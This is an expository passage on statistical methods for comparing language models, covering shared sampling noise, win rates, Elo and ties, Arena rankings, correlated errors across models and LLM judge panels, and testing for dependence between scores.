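Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared two small Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, on the college computer science questions in MMLU. Coupled generation needed 40% fewer samples than independent generation to estimate the gap between the models to within about 3.4 points. For the most similar pairs of models, the reduction reached 75%, which implies that coupling cut the variance by about three quarters.

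Sharing random seeds saved essentially nothing for very different models, because the random variation in their results was still uncorrelated. Some pairs of models also gained nothing on GSM8K or HumanEval. The theory guarantees a gain when there are only two possible answers. With more possible one-token answers, it guarantees a gain only if the models' probabilities are close enough. Longer answers probably weaken the correlation further, because once two texts diverge, the same random numbers are applied to different probabilities.

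The 40% and 75% figures come from questions that the models answered with a single letter. An evaluator who can read the models' probabilities could calculate the expected scores on such questions without sampling. Coupling is more useful for longer answers, where that calculation is impractical, but the saving there is less certain.

The method also requires the models to share a vocabulary, since it assigns one random number to each token. Small differences are easy to handle by giving the missing tokens zero probability. For models with very different vocabularies, Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest converting both to generate text one character at a time, but warn that the approximations this requires might change which model performs better. The method therefore best suits a developer comparing two versions of one model.

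### Why win rates change

Coupling can change a win rate even though it leaves the mean gap alone. A win occurs when one score exceeds the other, so its probability depends on how the two scores combine. Take one right-or-wrong item with two possible answers, on which A is right with probability p_A and B with a lower probability p_B. If a tie counts as a win for neither, the win rates are:

| Noise | A's win rate | B's win rate |
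|---|---|---|
| Separate | p_A(1 − p_B) | p_B(1 − p_A) |
| Shared | p_A − p_B | 0 |

In both rows, A's win rate minus B's is p_A − p_B, so with only two models the leader stays the same. With three or more, the ranking can change. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with three models and two equally common prompts. Each win rate below is an average over both prompts and both opponents:

| | m1 | m2 | m3 |
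|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being right, first prompt | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Chance of being right, second prompt | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Accuracy | 0.700 | 0.690 | 0.695 |
| Win rate, separate noise, ties not counted as wins | 0.1545 | 0.1568 | 0.1623 |
| Win rate, shared noise, ties not counted as wins | 0.0525 | 0.0225 | 0.0300 |
| Win rate, either kind of noise, ties as half a win | 0.5038 | 0.4963 | 0.5000 |

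With separate noise, m1 beats m2 on the first prompt with probability 0.40 × 0.52 = 0.208 and m3 with probability 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.200. On the second prompt, the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.11, so m1's average win rate across the four comparisons is 0.1545. With shared noise, m1 never wins on the first prompt, and its average falls to 0.0525. The ranking also changes, from m3 first and m1 last with separate noise to m1 first and m2 last with shared noise.

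Corvelo Benz and colleagues conclude that randomness in generation may confound the apparent advantage of one model over another. A simpler explanation for the example is that these win rates ignore losses. On the first prompt, all three models win often by luck, and m3 gets credit for its wins without a penalty for its losses.

Win rates under shared noise do not always rank models by accuracy either. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time on each of two prompts, a second is always right on one prompt but right 15% of the time on the other, and a third is right half the time on both. The second model has the highest win rate, 0.225 against 0.1625 for the first, although its accuracy is lower, at 57.5%.

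Counting a tie as half a win removes the disagreement for right-or-wrong scores. Let h be 1 if A wins, ½ if the two tie and 0 if A loses. Because s_A − s_B can only be 1, 0 or −1,

h = ½ + ½(s_A − s_B)

The expected value of h is therefore ½ plus half the gap in accuracy, regardless of how the two scores are linked. In the three-model example, the models now rank by accuracy under both kinds of noise.

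This fails for finer scores, because a win by one mark then counts as much as a win by nine. The formula uses the sign of s_A − s_B instead of the difference, and the average sign depends on how the scores are linked. Suppose A is equally likely to earn 3, 4, 5, 7 or 9 marks on an essay, and B is equally likely to earn 1, 2, 6, 8 or 10. If their marks are independent, A wins in 13 of the 25 combinations, or 52% of the time. If the same luck sets both marks, so that A and B earn their lowest marks together, their second lowest together, and so on, A wins only 40% of the time. In both cases there are no ties, and the mean mark is 5.6 for A and 5.4 for B.

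To see how large the effect is in practice, Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested six Llama models on 500 questions that people had put to chatbots, using ten seeds per question. Three of the models were compressed copies of the 8B model. GPT-4o judged each pair of answers and could declare a tie, which counted as a win for neither:

| Model | Average win rate, shared noise | Average win rate, separate noise |
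|---|---|---|
| 8B | 36.7% | 38.6% |
| 8B, 8-bit copy | 35.6% | 38.3% |
| 8B, first 4-bit copy | 33.4% | 34.6% |
| 8B, second 4-bit copy | 31.6% | 33.1% |
| 3B | 27.9% | 28.3% |
| 1B | 16.5% | 16.6% |

The averages ranked the models in the same order with separate and shared noise. The 8B model and its 8-bit copy were statistically tied for first place with separate noise, but the original was clearly ahead with shared noise. Shared noise also produced 24% more ties between these two, as expected for near-identical models. The published intervals extend only about 0.2 points either side. With 500 questions, intervals that narrow can hardly account for the choice of questions, so the original's clear lead may not hold on other questions.

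### Ties and Elo points

Rating systems often express a win rate in Elo points, a scale that comes from chess. A gap in Elo points is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the odds of winning, so odds of ten to one correspond to 400 points. If an evaluator leaves out ties, the Elo gap between two systems depends on how much they share, even when their accuracies do not change. In the worked comparison, A's accuracy is always 70% and B's 60%:

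| What links the two scores | Only A right | Only B right | Ties | A's share of decisive comparisons (ties left out) | Elo gap, ties left out | A's win rate, ties as half a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28% | 18% | 54% | 61% | 77 | 55% |
| Item difficulty | 20.5% | 10.5% | 69% | 66% | 116 | 55% |
| Difficulty, plus an average residual covariance of 0.05 | 15.5% | 5.5% | 79% | 74% | 180 | 55% |
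| Difficulty and fully shared luck | 10% | 0% | 90% | 100% | Infinite | 55% |

The residual covariance turns some items that only one system got right into ties. It removes the same number of items from both columns, so the smaller column shrinks proportionally more and the stronger system's odds of winning an untied item rise. Counting each tie as half a win gives an Elo gap of about 35 points in every row. An Elo gap is therefore hard to interpret unless its publisher also reports how ties were counted and how common they were.

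### Chess openings played twice

Chess programmers face a similar problem when they test a new version of a program against the old one. Each game starts from a prepared opening, and some openings favour White. Fishtest, the testing system for the chess program Stockfish, pairs two games from the same opening, with the versions swapping colours, and scores them as a unit. *Fishtest Mathematics* calls this the pentanomial model because a pair has five possible totals (0, ½, 1, 1½ and 2), with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. The older trinomial model treats each game separately, as a win, draw or loss.

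Let b be the amount by which an opening raises White's expected score. A program with an average score of μ expects μ + b when it plays White and μ − b when it plays Black, so b cancels from the total. If σ² is the variance of single-game scores and chance in the two games is independent given the opening, then

Var(pair total) = 2σ² − 2E[b²]

An analyst who treats the games as independent uses 2σ² and gets an error bar that is too wide. Stockfish also uses the difference between the two variances to measure how unbalanced the openings are.

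In an early experiment, reported in the online discussion *Fixed nodes games and the pentanomial model*, Laskos (2019) found that scoring games in pairs reduced the variance modestly, by 12% with an ordinary collection of openings and by 9% with a supposedly balanced selection. Contributors to the discussion wondered whether the reduction came from unbalanced openings or from the close relationship between the two programs.

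The openings could account for most of the reduction. A rough estimate in *Fixed nodes games and the pentanomial model* puts the standard deviation of their bias at about 70 Elo points. Between evenly matched programs, 70 points change the expected score by about 0.10, so E[b²] is about 0.01. If half the games are draws, σ² is about 0.125 and the predicted reduction is 8%. The openings were selected for balance, but this is weak evidence against the explanation because the selection relied on Stockfish's own evaluations.

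The Stockfish project also sets the thresholds for its tests in "normalized Elo", which measures the difference in strength between two versions relative to the noise in their results. The expected length of a test then depends only on the thresholds, not on the share of draws or the choice of openings.

### One score per model in a voting arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, cannot replay an opening in the same way. A user submits a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one or declares a tie. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. If θ is the logarithm of a model's strength, then, leaving ties aside,

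log[P(A beats B) / P(B beats A)] = θ_A − θ_B

Odds therefore multiply along a chain. If A beats B by two to one and B beats C by three to one, A must beat C by six to one, even if A and C have never been compared. This is a strong assumption when different pairs were compared on different prompts.

Suppose A and B are identical models that have never been compared directly. Each beats a third model, C, on 75% of coding prompts and 50% of writing prompts, with no ties. If 80% of A's prompts against C involve coding and the rest involve writing, A wins 70% of the votes. If only 20% of B's prompts against C involve coding, B wins 55%. This difference in prompt mix biases the Bradley–Terry estimate, which puts A 112 Elo points ahead of B.

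Arena reduces this risk by choosing pairs of models without regard to who the user is. It also corrects for comparing some pairs more often than others by weighting each vote by one divided by the probability of choosing that pair (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, 2026). Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* states that this reweighting keeps scores unbiased whatever the sampling probabilities. The reweighting does not correct for changes in the prompts between the periods when different models were available. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) names the unannounced removal of models as one cause of unreliable rankings.

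The prompts changed in May 2026, when Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into comparisons. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, these chats contain longer and harder prompts and more coding, and none of the votes are ties. The new votes also favoured the answer on the left, and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term to the Bradley–Terry fit for each of these two biases, but neither term adjusts for the different prompts, so models with different shares of the new votes are not strictly comparable. *compar:IA* (2026), the French government's voting site, calls the positions in its own Bradley–Terry ranking indicative, because they depend on the prompts, the users and who chooses to take part.

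If users disagree, one score per model is not enough, even when every pair of models is compared on the same mix of prompts. Haghtalab and colleagues describe two populations of users who rank six models, a to f. In the first, 60% of users rank them from a (best) to f (worst), and the other 40% rank them in reverse. In the second, every user's favourite is a, b or c. The votes for each pair of models split the same way in both populations, so the Bradley–Terry model gives both the same ranking, with f last. That ranking suits the second population, but it puts the favourite of 40% of the first population last.

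A win rate can even favour the model with the lower average score. Suppose A is 300 Elo points better than B on 60% of tasks and 600 points worse on the rest. A wins 85% of votes on the first group and 3% on the second, or 52% overall with no ties, but B's average score is 60 points higher. Aiyer and Shao (2026) show in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* that collecting single votes from more users cannot solve this problem. Recovering the average requires repeated votes by the same user on the same pair and task, although the number needed grows slowly as the gap shrinks. An early Arena data set had fewer than three votes per user across all pairs.

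The frequency of ties on Arena also depends on the prompts. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed three sets of Arena votes, in which 30–40% were ties. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones, while the closeness of the two models' ratings made little difference. In the worked comparison, ties were also more common on easy items (86%) than on hard ones (52%).

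Many rating systems treat a tie as half a win, which pulls the two models' ratings together. When Tang and colleagues left ties out of the rating updates, predictions of later votes, including ties, improved by a relative 0.5–3.0% on average. This is a reason to leave ties out when the aim is to predict votes, but the rating gap then depends more heavily on what the two models share.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found dependence between similar models' results in 1.8 million Arena votes. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, equivalent to a gap of 105 Elo points. Their results against the same other opponents implied only 60.3%, or 73 points. With ties left out, the log-odds of one version of a model beating another were 1.37 times as large as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. The multiplier was 1.26 for models of different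 sizes from the same generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company.

Correlated noise would explain this. If the appeal of each answer is the model's score plus random noise, and the two noises have correlation ρ, the noise in the difference is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so the better model wins more often when ρ is positive. A multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47, if the noise of unrelated models is uncorrelated. Related models also tied more often, in 43–44% of votes compared with 35% for unrelated models. When Bakshi and colleagues counted ties as half wins, the three multipliers fell to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. Counting ties as half wins would have removed the effect of correlated noise entirely if answers were scored only as right or wrong, but preferences between answers are more fine-grained.

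Differences in prompts do not seem to be the cause, since adjusting each pair's votes to a common prompt mix barely changed the multipliers. However, the adjustment can only use broad prompt categories, and it is impossible to tell from the votes whether the correlation arises within a single vote or from differences between voters.

The effect hardly changes the overall leaderboard, because about 89% of the votes are between unrelated models. Correcting for it moved no model by more than 8 Elo points. The effect matters more to a company testing whether its new version beats the old one. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes between two related models gave an estimate of their win rate, excluding ties, with a typical error of 3 percentage points. More direct votes would reduce that error, but estimates from votes against other opponents stayed about 2.5 percentage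 points off regardless of the number of votes.

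## Errors that stay correlated after difficulty is accounted for

Related models' results on Arena stayed correlated after adjustment for prompt type. Shared training could explain this. Two models may have been trained on the same web pages, built from the same base model or fine-tuned by the same developer. If a widely copied page gives the wrong date for a battle, models trained on it will tend to repeat that date, and a label such as "easy history question" does not predict this shared error.

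If we condition on the exact question, a wrong date that misleads both models only lowers their expected scores, and the residuals of separate runs stay independent. If we condition only on a summary, such as the question's difficulty level or its correct answer, the scores stay dependent, because a mistake by one model makes it more likely that the question is one that misleads both.

### The same errors on the same questions

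Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured the dependence both ways. They collected about 350 answers from each of 15 models to each of 529 Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate. They expressed each error in powers of ten, so an estimate 100 times too high has an error of 2.

Errors in separate answers from one model had correlations between −0.01 and 0.03 given the question and the run, as expected under independent sampling. Across questions, the correlation was 0.91 for two answers from the same model and 0.59 for answers from different models. The run mattered because some models received different versions of the prompt in different runs. Without accounting for these differences, the residual correlation for one model reached 0.65, so E has to include the prompt as well as the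 question.

Although the answers were independent given the question, averaging 30 answers from one model reduced its error by a median of only 1.7%. The reduction would have been 74–79% if the answers had also been unbiased on each question.

All the models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but this trend explains little of the correlation between their errors. By measures that limit the influence of extreme quantities, two models' average errors on a question had a correlation of about 0.65, and removing the trend left it between 0.60 and 0.69. The cause of the remaining correlation is unknown. Shared training text, the wording of the questions and mistakes in the answer key would all produce it, although removing the 5.5% of questions with doubtful answers changed the models' average errors by only about 5%.

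Multiple-choice tests offer another measure, which is how often two models pick the same wrong option when both are wrong. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues calculated it for every pair of models on two public leaderboards. The last three rows come from a regression that holds the other listed factors equal:

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
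| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same answer when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if wrong options were chosen at random | 13% | 33% |
| Increase if the models share a developer | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Increase if they share an architecture | 7.6 points | Not available |
| Increase if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

On HELM, whether two models make the same mistakes depends far more on their accuracy than on who developed them, so picking two strong models from different companies does not ensure that their mistakes differ.

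However, the random baseline understates how often independent models would agree, because wrong options are rarely equally tempting. If three wrong options attract 60%, 30% and 10% of mistakes, two models that choose independently given the question will still agree 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46% of the time when both are wrong. A faulty answer key also increases agreement, because good models choose the same right answer and are marked wrong. This could explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors.

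The most extreme pair on HELM was Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, which gave the same wrong answer to all but about four of the roughly 3,100 questions they both got wrong. Tempting options cannot plausibly explain that much agreement. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the two models, but a shared base model would be an obvious explanation.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast the probability of "yes" on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. An error is the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The three pairs of models had error correlations of 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82, and Spiro concludes that the models amount to a single oracle with noise.

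That conclusion is too strong, because both errors contain the same outcome. Suppose half the questions end in yes, and two forecasters each toss their own coin to choose a forecast of 30% or 70%. The covariance of their errors is the variance of the outcome, 0.25. Each error has a variance of 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29, so the correlation is 0.86, even though the forecasts are independent. Calculating the correlation separately for the yes questions and the no questions would remove this effect. All three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared tendency.

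### Programs written by coding agents

Finished programs normally give the same result every time, so all the dependence between two of them comes from which tests they fail.

Ron and colleagues gave coding agents the specification that Knight and Leveson had given their students. Of 69 combinations of harness, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed 200 preliminary tests. On a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the shared failures traced back to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

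Majority voting still helped. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. If failures were independent, the average for three would be at most

3 × (387/1,000,000)² × 1,000,000 = 0.45

The benefit was also uneven. Of the possible groups of three, 68% had no failures, while the rest averaged about 416 failures, more than a typical single program had.

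*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the average chance of passing every test from 0.88 to 0.91. That increase was 44% of the gain expected if the programs failed independently, and the share dropped below 30% when one model wrote all the programs.

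Differences in test difficulty may explain part of that shortfall. If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests, this analysis puts the expected number of shared failures at F₁F₂/T, which treats all tests as equally hard. For two programs that each fail 10 of 100 tests, the formula gives one shared failure. But if all the failures fall among 20 difficult tests, independence within that group gives 10 × 10/20 = 5. Nogueira and colleagues reduce the problem by analysing edge cases separately from ordinary tests. They also read the code and found that programs with different patterns of failure often contained the same fault, so a low overlap in failures can understate how much two programs' faults overlap.

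### Panels of judges

Evaluators often ask several language models to judge the same outputs and take a majority vote, hoping the judges' mistakes will cancel out. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli tested this with nine judges from seven model families. Each judge classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct.

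The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. By the earlier formula for clusters, an average correlation of r multiplies the variance of the mean of k errors by 1 + (k − 1)r. Dividing k by this factor gives the number of effective votes, meaning independent votes that would be equally precise:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

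All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If their errors were independent, their individual error rates of 28% to 36% would predict only 0.04 such items. In about half of the 51, the judges saw a contradiction where the annotators saw none. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) likewise reports that a majority vote of five judges did not beat the best single judge when comparing pairs of systems.

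If the judges had voted independently given the correct label and one of three difficulty levels, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. Kohli attributes only 6.8% of the 22-point gap to difficulty, or 13.5% using ten levels instead of three. But the levels reflect how much human annotators disagreed, and a sentence pair that people find clear may still be hard for language models.

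Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied models that judged which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were worth about 1.4 independent ones. Across six strong judges, adjusting for difficulty hardly changed the average correlation, from 0.465 to 0.467. However, the measure of difficulty came from weaker judges, whose errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the strong judges, so it could not have explained why the strong judges' errors coincide.

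Choosing judges from different developers reduces the correlation between their errors only slightly, if at all. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between strong judges from different providers and 0.40 among three Gemini models. Adding five weaker judges to the six strong ones doubled the effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. A panel can have more effective votes and still be less accurate because effective votes measure the noise in an average.

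Treating every vote as independent makes a comparison look more certain than it is. For a panel of ten weaker judges with an average correlation of 0.206, the true variance of the mean vote is 1 + 9 × 0.206 = 2.85 times the variance calculated under independence, so the error bar is too narrow by a factor of 1.7. Hossain and colleagues drew repeated samples of 100 items from one category of questions. A test that treated the 1,000 votes as independent found a significant winner in 79% of the samples, while a test that used one result per item found one in 52%. The item-level test is a paired analysis, and it stays valid however strongly the judges' errors on an item are correlated.

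Accounting for correlation also improves predictions of a panel's accuracy. For panels built from a single model, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that predictions assuming independence were typically wrong by 8 to 9 percentage points. Including the measured correlation reduced the error to less than 1 point.

### One judge for both competitors

A judge who gives every answer one point too many raises both competitors' scores equally, so the error cancels from the gap between them. *Scoring What Matters* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) uses this cancellation to save money. When two versions of a model give identical answers to a prompt, their shared score cancels whatever its value, so nobody needs to pay a judge for it. Even after the evaluators had reused stored scores, skipping these calls eliminated 56% of the remaining judge calls in tests of one small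 model and 90% in tests of another, without changing the measured gaps.

Calculating the error bar can require scores that are not needed to calculate the average gap. Suppose the old version gives answer P on one run and Q on the next, while the new version gives Q and then P. The average gap is zero whatever scores the judge gives P and Q. But if P scores 6 and Q scores 8, the differences are 2 and −2, with a sample variance of 8. Zhang and colleagues calculate the error bar from these differences, which accounts for any dependence between the two versions' answers. The error bar is valid for a fixed judge and does not include variation between repeated judgments or the judge's bias.

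In practice, only part of a shared error cancels. *Wrong Together* (2026) examines language models that simulate users in different countries. The simulators shared 58% of the variance in their errors. About two thirds of that shared variance was also the same in every country, so it cancelled in comparisons between countries. The rest, 21% of the total variance, remained in those comparisons, and disagreement between simulators could not reveal it.

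When a judge simply accepts or rejects each answer, equal error rates shrink the gap instead of cancelling. Let t be the share of right answers that the judge accepts and f the share of wrong ones. A competitor with true accuracy p then gets a judged score of

f + (t − f)p

If t and f are the same for both competitors, the judged gap is (t − f) times the true gap. In the worked comparison, where A is right 70% of the time and B 60%, a judge with t = 0.9 and f = 0.3 gives them 72% and 66%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6 but A still leads. If B writes more persuasively and the judge accepts half of its wrong answers, B's judged score rises to 74% and the ranking reverses.

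Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, found that such differences are large. Three judges assessed solutions by 35 coding agents to 250 problems from SWE-bench Verified, with the benchmark's tests as the reference. GPT-6 Sol accepted between 2% and 69% of the failed solutions, depending on which agent wrote them. On the same problems, the judges accepted failed solutions from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. An agent's style can also matter. In a separate test of customer-service agents, one judge reversed a nine-point gap by penalizing a procedural habit that the official scoring ignored.

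A valid paired error bar doesn't protect against this bias, because it reflects only the uncertainty in the judged gap. In one comparison between two versions of a coding agent built on Claude, the tests measured a change of −0.4 points, with a 95% interval from −5.2 to 4.4. GPT-5 mini's judgments gave a change of +8.0 points and GPT-6 Sol's gave +9.6, and both intervals excluded zero. Agreement between the judges is weak evidence of a real improvement if both accept the same kind of failed solution. In 8 of 60 combinations of judge and version pair, the judge found a significant improvement where the tests were inconclusive. None of the significant improvements turned into a significant decline.

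Correcting a judge's scores for a new version with error rates measured on the old one can make the comparison less accurate. Suppose B is the old version and A the new one, and the judge accepts 30% of B's wrong answers but 45% of A's. A's judged score is 76.5%, so the raw gap is 10.5 points, close to the true 10 because the bias offsets the shrinkage. Applying B's error rates to A gives (0.765 − 0.30)/0.60 = 77.5%, which puts A 17.5 points ahead of B's known 60%. On Li's coding data, this kind of correction raised the average error of a comparison from 3.8 points to 19.5.

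A judge can also favour a competitor because the two make the same mistakes. Suppose a judge model's answers are used as the key. The judge is right on the easiest 80% of questions, A on the easiest 90% and B on the easiest 60%. When the judge and a competitor are both wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time. B then scores 72%, with 60 points from correct answers and 12 from shared mistakes. A scores 86%, because it gains 6 points from shared mistakes but loses 10 where it is right and the judge is wrong. The gap falls from 30 points to 14. If B comes from the judge's own developer and they share 90% of those mistakes, B scores 78% and the gap falls to 8. Kim and colleagues found that judges on HELM underrated models stronger than themselves and tended to inflate weaker models' scores most when those models came from the judge's own provider.

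The judges' votes alone cannot reveal a shared preference for long or well-formatted answers, because agreement about style looks like agreement about quality. *VoirDire* (2026) therefore uses paired changes to superficial features to find which ones affect the judges' scores, and gives less weight to judgments that depend on those features.

### Accuracy without an answer key

Shared mistakes do more damage when there is no answer key at all. Take the simple case in which each program is equally accurate on both classes, and let p₁ be the accuracy of program 1. If a₁₂ is the share of items on which programs 1 and 2 agree, independence given the correct class implies

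2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

With a third program, the three agreement rates determine all three accuracies:

(2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

If the errors of programs 1 and 2 have a covariance of c, the fraction of items on which they agree is 2c higher than it would be if their errors were uncorrelated, and the formula counts this extra agreement as accuracy. When all three programs share errors to the same degree, all three accuracy estimates are too high, as in the earlier example.

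If only two of the three programs share errors, the method also creates a false gap in accuracy that favors those two. Suppose all three are right 80% of the time, programs 1 and 2 agree on 82% of items, and each agrees with program 3 on 68%, as expected if their errors are independent of program 3's. The formula estimates accuracies of 90% for programs 1 and 2 and 72.5% for program 3.

Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues also derived exact equations that allow for correlated errors, but nobody can solve them. With three programs, the equations have 15 unknowns (the original seven plus eight correlations), and the vote counts still provide only seven independent values.

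### Stacked release tests

Developers may also require a new model to pass every test in a set before release. The set is less strict than it looks if a flaw that escapes one test tends to escape the others. Pollanen (2026), in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, calculates the effect for a pool of 1,000 flawed models and 10 good ones. A flawed model passes any one test with probability 0.3, and a good one fails it with probability 0.05. The goal is for 99% of the released models to be good.

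With independent tests, eight are enough. About 1,000 × 0.3⁸ = 0.07 flawed models and 10 × 0.95⁸ = 6.6 good ones pass them all. To represent dependence, Pollanen gives each model a hidden score on every test, which must exceed a threshold for a pass. These scores are correlated among flawed models, and equally so among good ones:

| Correlation of hidden scores | Tests needed | Good models that pass them all |
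|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 13 | 56% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 10% |

In this model, a developer who runs 20 tests and assumes they are independent would expect almost none of the released models to be flawed, but at a correlation of 0.3 about one in seven would be. Real tests may depend on one another in other ways.

Allowing for correlation helps little if its assumed value is a guess. In another of Pollanen's examples, a team uses 12 tests to screen 500 candidate models, 10 of which are good. The team assumes a correlation of 0.2 and expects to release 0.4 flawed models. If the true correlation is 0.4, the expected number is 4.3, and the share of released models that are good falls from 94% to 62%.

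## Testing the assumption and bounding the error

A guessed correlation can be badly wrong, so it is better to measure the dependence between scores when the data allow it. Error bars rebuilt from variance components need this check, as do accuracy estimates made without an answer key, but the ordinary paired error bar does not.

### Repeated runs

The most direct test runs both systems several times on the same items:

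1. Choose a condition that might link the scores, such as the random seed, the server or the set of few-shot examples.
2. Run A and B on every item in several sessions. Both systems meet the same value of the condition within a session, and each session has a new value.
3. Calculate the covariance between A's and B's scores from the same session.
4. Calculate the covariance between A's scores from one session and B's scores from another, using the same overall means.
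5. Subtract the second covariance from the first.

Item difficulty stays the same from session to session, so it adds equally to the within-session and between-session covariances and cancels in their difference. Shared luck adds only to the within-session covariance, so the difference estimates the average residual covariance. If the worked comparison of 150 items gave a covariance of 0.125 within sessions and 0.075 between them, the estimated residual covariance would be 0.05, the value that made the rebuilt error bar too wide in the earlier example.

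With right-or-wrong scores and two sessions, the calculation reduces to counting the items on which both systems' results changed. Suppose both changed in the same direction on 18 items and in opposite directions on 3. The estimate is

(18 − 3) / (2 × 150) = 0.05

If there were no shared luck, the two kinds of change would be equally likely. A fair coin tossed 21 times gives a split at least this uneven with probability 0.0015.

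If there is no dependence, the estimate of residual covariance from 150 items and two sessions has a standard error of about 0.014. Five sessions would halve that error. The two-session test could easily miss a residual covariance of 0.02, but a covariance of that size would change the standard error of the gap only from 4.5 points to 4.2.

The coin-toss calculation assumes that items vary independently. If a shared seed or a slow server affects a whole session, the evaluator should run many sessions and base the error bar on the variation between them.

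Wang recommends pairing every run of A with every run of B, which gives more precise estimates when the runs are interchangeable. If sessions have their own conditions, the analyst must keep the session labels, because pairing runs across sessions weakens the dependence being tested. Averages over a few runs are still noisy, so the variance of the gap in conditional means needs a correction. Wang found that omitting this correction gave a typical error of 70% in that variance with five runs per question on MATH500, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

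The test can only detect the effect of conditions that change between sessions. If every session uses the same prompt, the prompt's effect cancels out along with difficulty. Mistakes that both systems learned in training also cancel out. For example, a repeated-run test would detect nothing on the Fermi questions that Fortuna and Bertalanič studied, although the models clearly make similar mistakes.

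### Residuals after fitting a difficulty model

Yen's Q3, which the psychometrician Wendy Yen introduced in 1984, can detect mistakes that recur in every run. It requires results from many systems:

1. Fit a model of ability and difficulty, such as the Rasch model, to the table of results.
2. Subtract the fitted probability of success from each score.
3. Correlate A's residuals with B's across the items.
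4. Compare the result with the values that the same procedure gives on simulated data without dependence.

Yen used the method on pairs of test items. According to *Table 23.99 Largest residual correlations for items* in the Winsteps software manual, it also works on pairs of persons, who correspond to competitors here.

The last step is necessary because fitting the model distorts the correlations. The model estimates each item's difficulty from the systems' own results, so the residuals on an item add up to about zero. If one system's residual is high, the others' must be low on average. For n systems with equally variable residuals, the average correlation is about −1/(n − 1), which is −0.20 for six systems. With only two systems, the correlation is −1 whatever they have in common, so Q3 cannot be used with A and B alone.

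Leaving A and B out of the difficulty estimate removes this negative bias but can create a positive one. The other systems give only a noisy estimate of difficulty, and the part they miss stays in both residuals, as with the imperfect difficulty labels discussed earlier. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* used this leave-out version to check a judge's verdicts on pairs of criteria. The average residual correlation was positive on all four data sets, from 0.017 to 0.068. The same procedure gave a higher average every time on simulated data with no dependence, from 0.018 to 0.108.

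The positive averages were therefore not evidence of dependence, but some pairs of criteria did look dependent. Among pairs with similar wording, 14–24% exceeded the threshold for unusually high correlation, compared with 10–12% in the simulated data. An average over all pairs can hide dependence in a small group like this.

Christensen, Makransky and Horton (2017), in *Critical Values for Yen's Q3*, found that researchers had used cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.7 for residual correlations. Their simulations showed that no single cut-off suits every data set, because the expected range depends on the numbers of items and people. They recommend simulating data from the fitted model, refitting it each time and recording the largest residual correlation. For nine questions about hyperactivity in 566 children, the largest correlation was 0.34. Only 1% of the simulated data sets produced a value above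 0.24, so dependence was a better explanation than chance.

As a rougher guide, Christensen and colleagues suggest treating a correlation as suspicious if it is more than 0.2 above the average for all pairs. The average for the nine questions was −0.12, almost exactly the −1/8 that the fit alone would produce.

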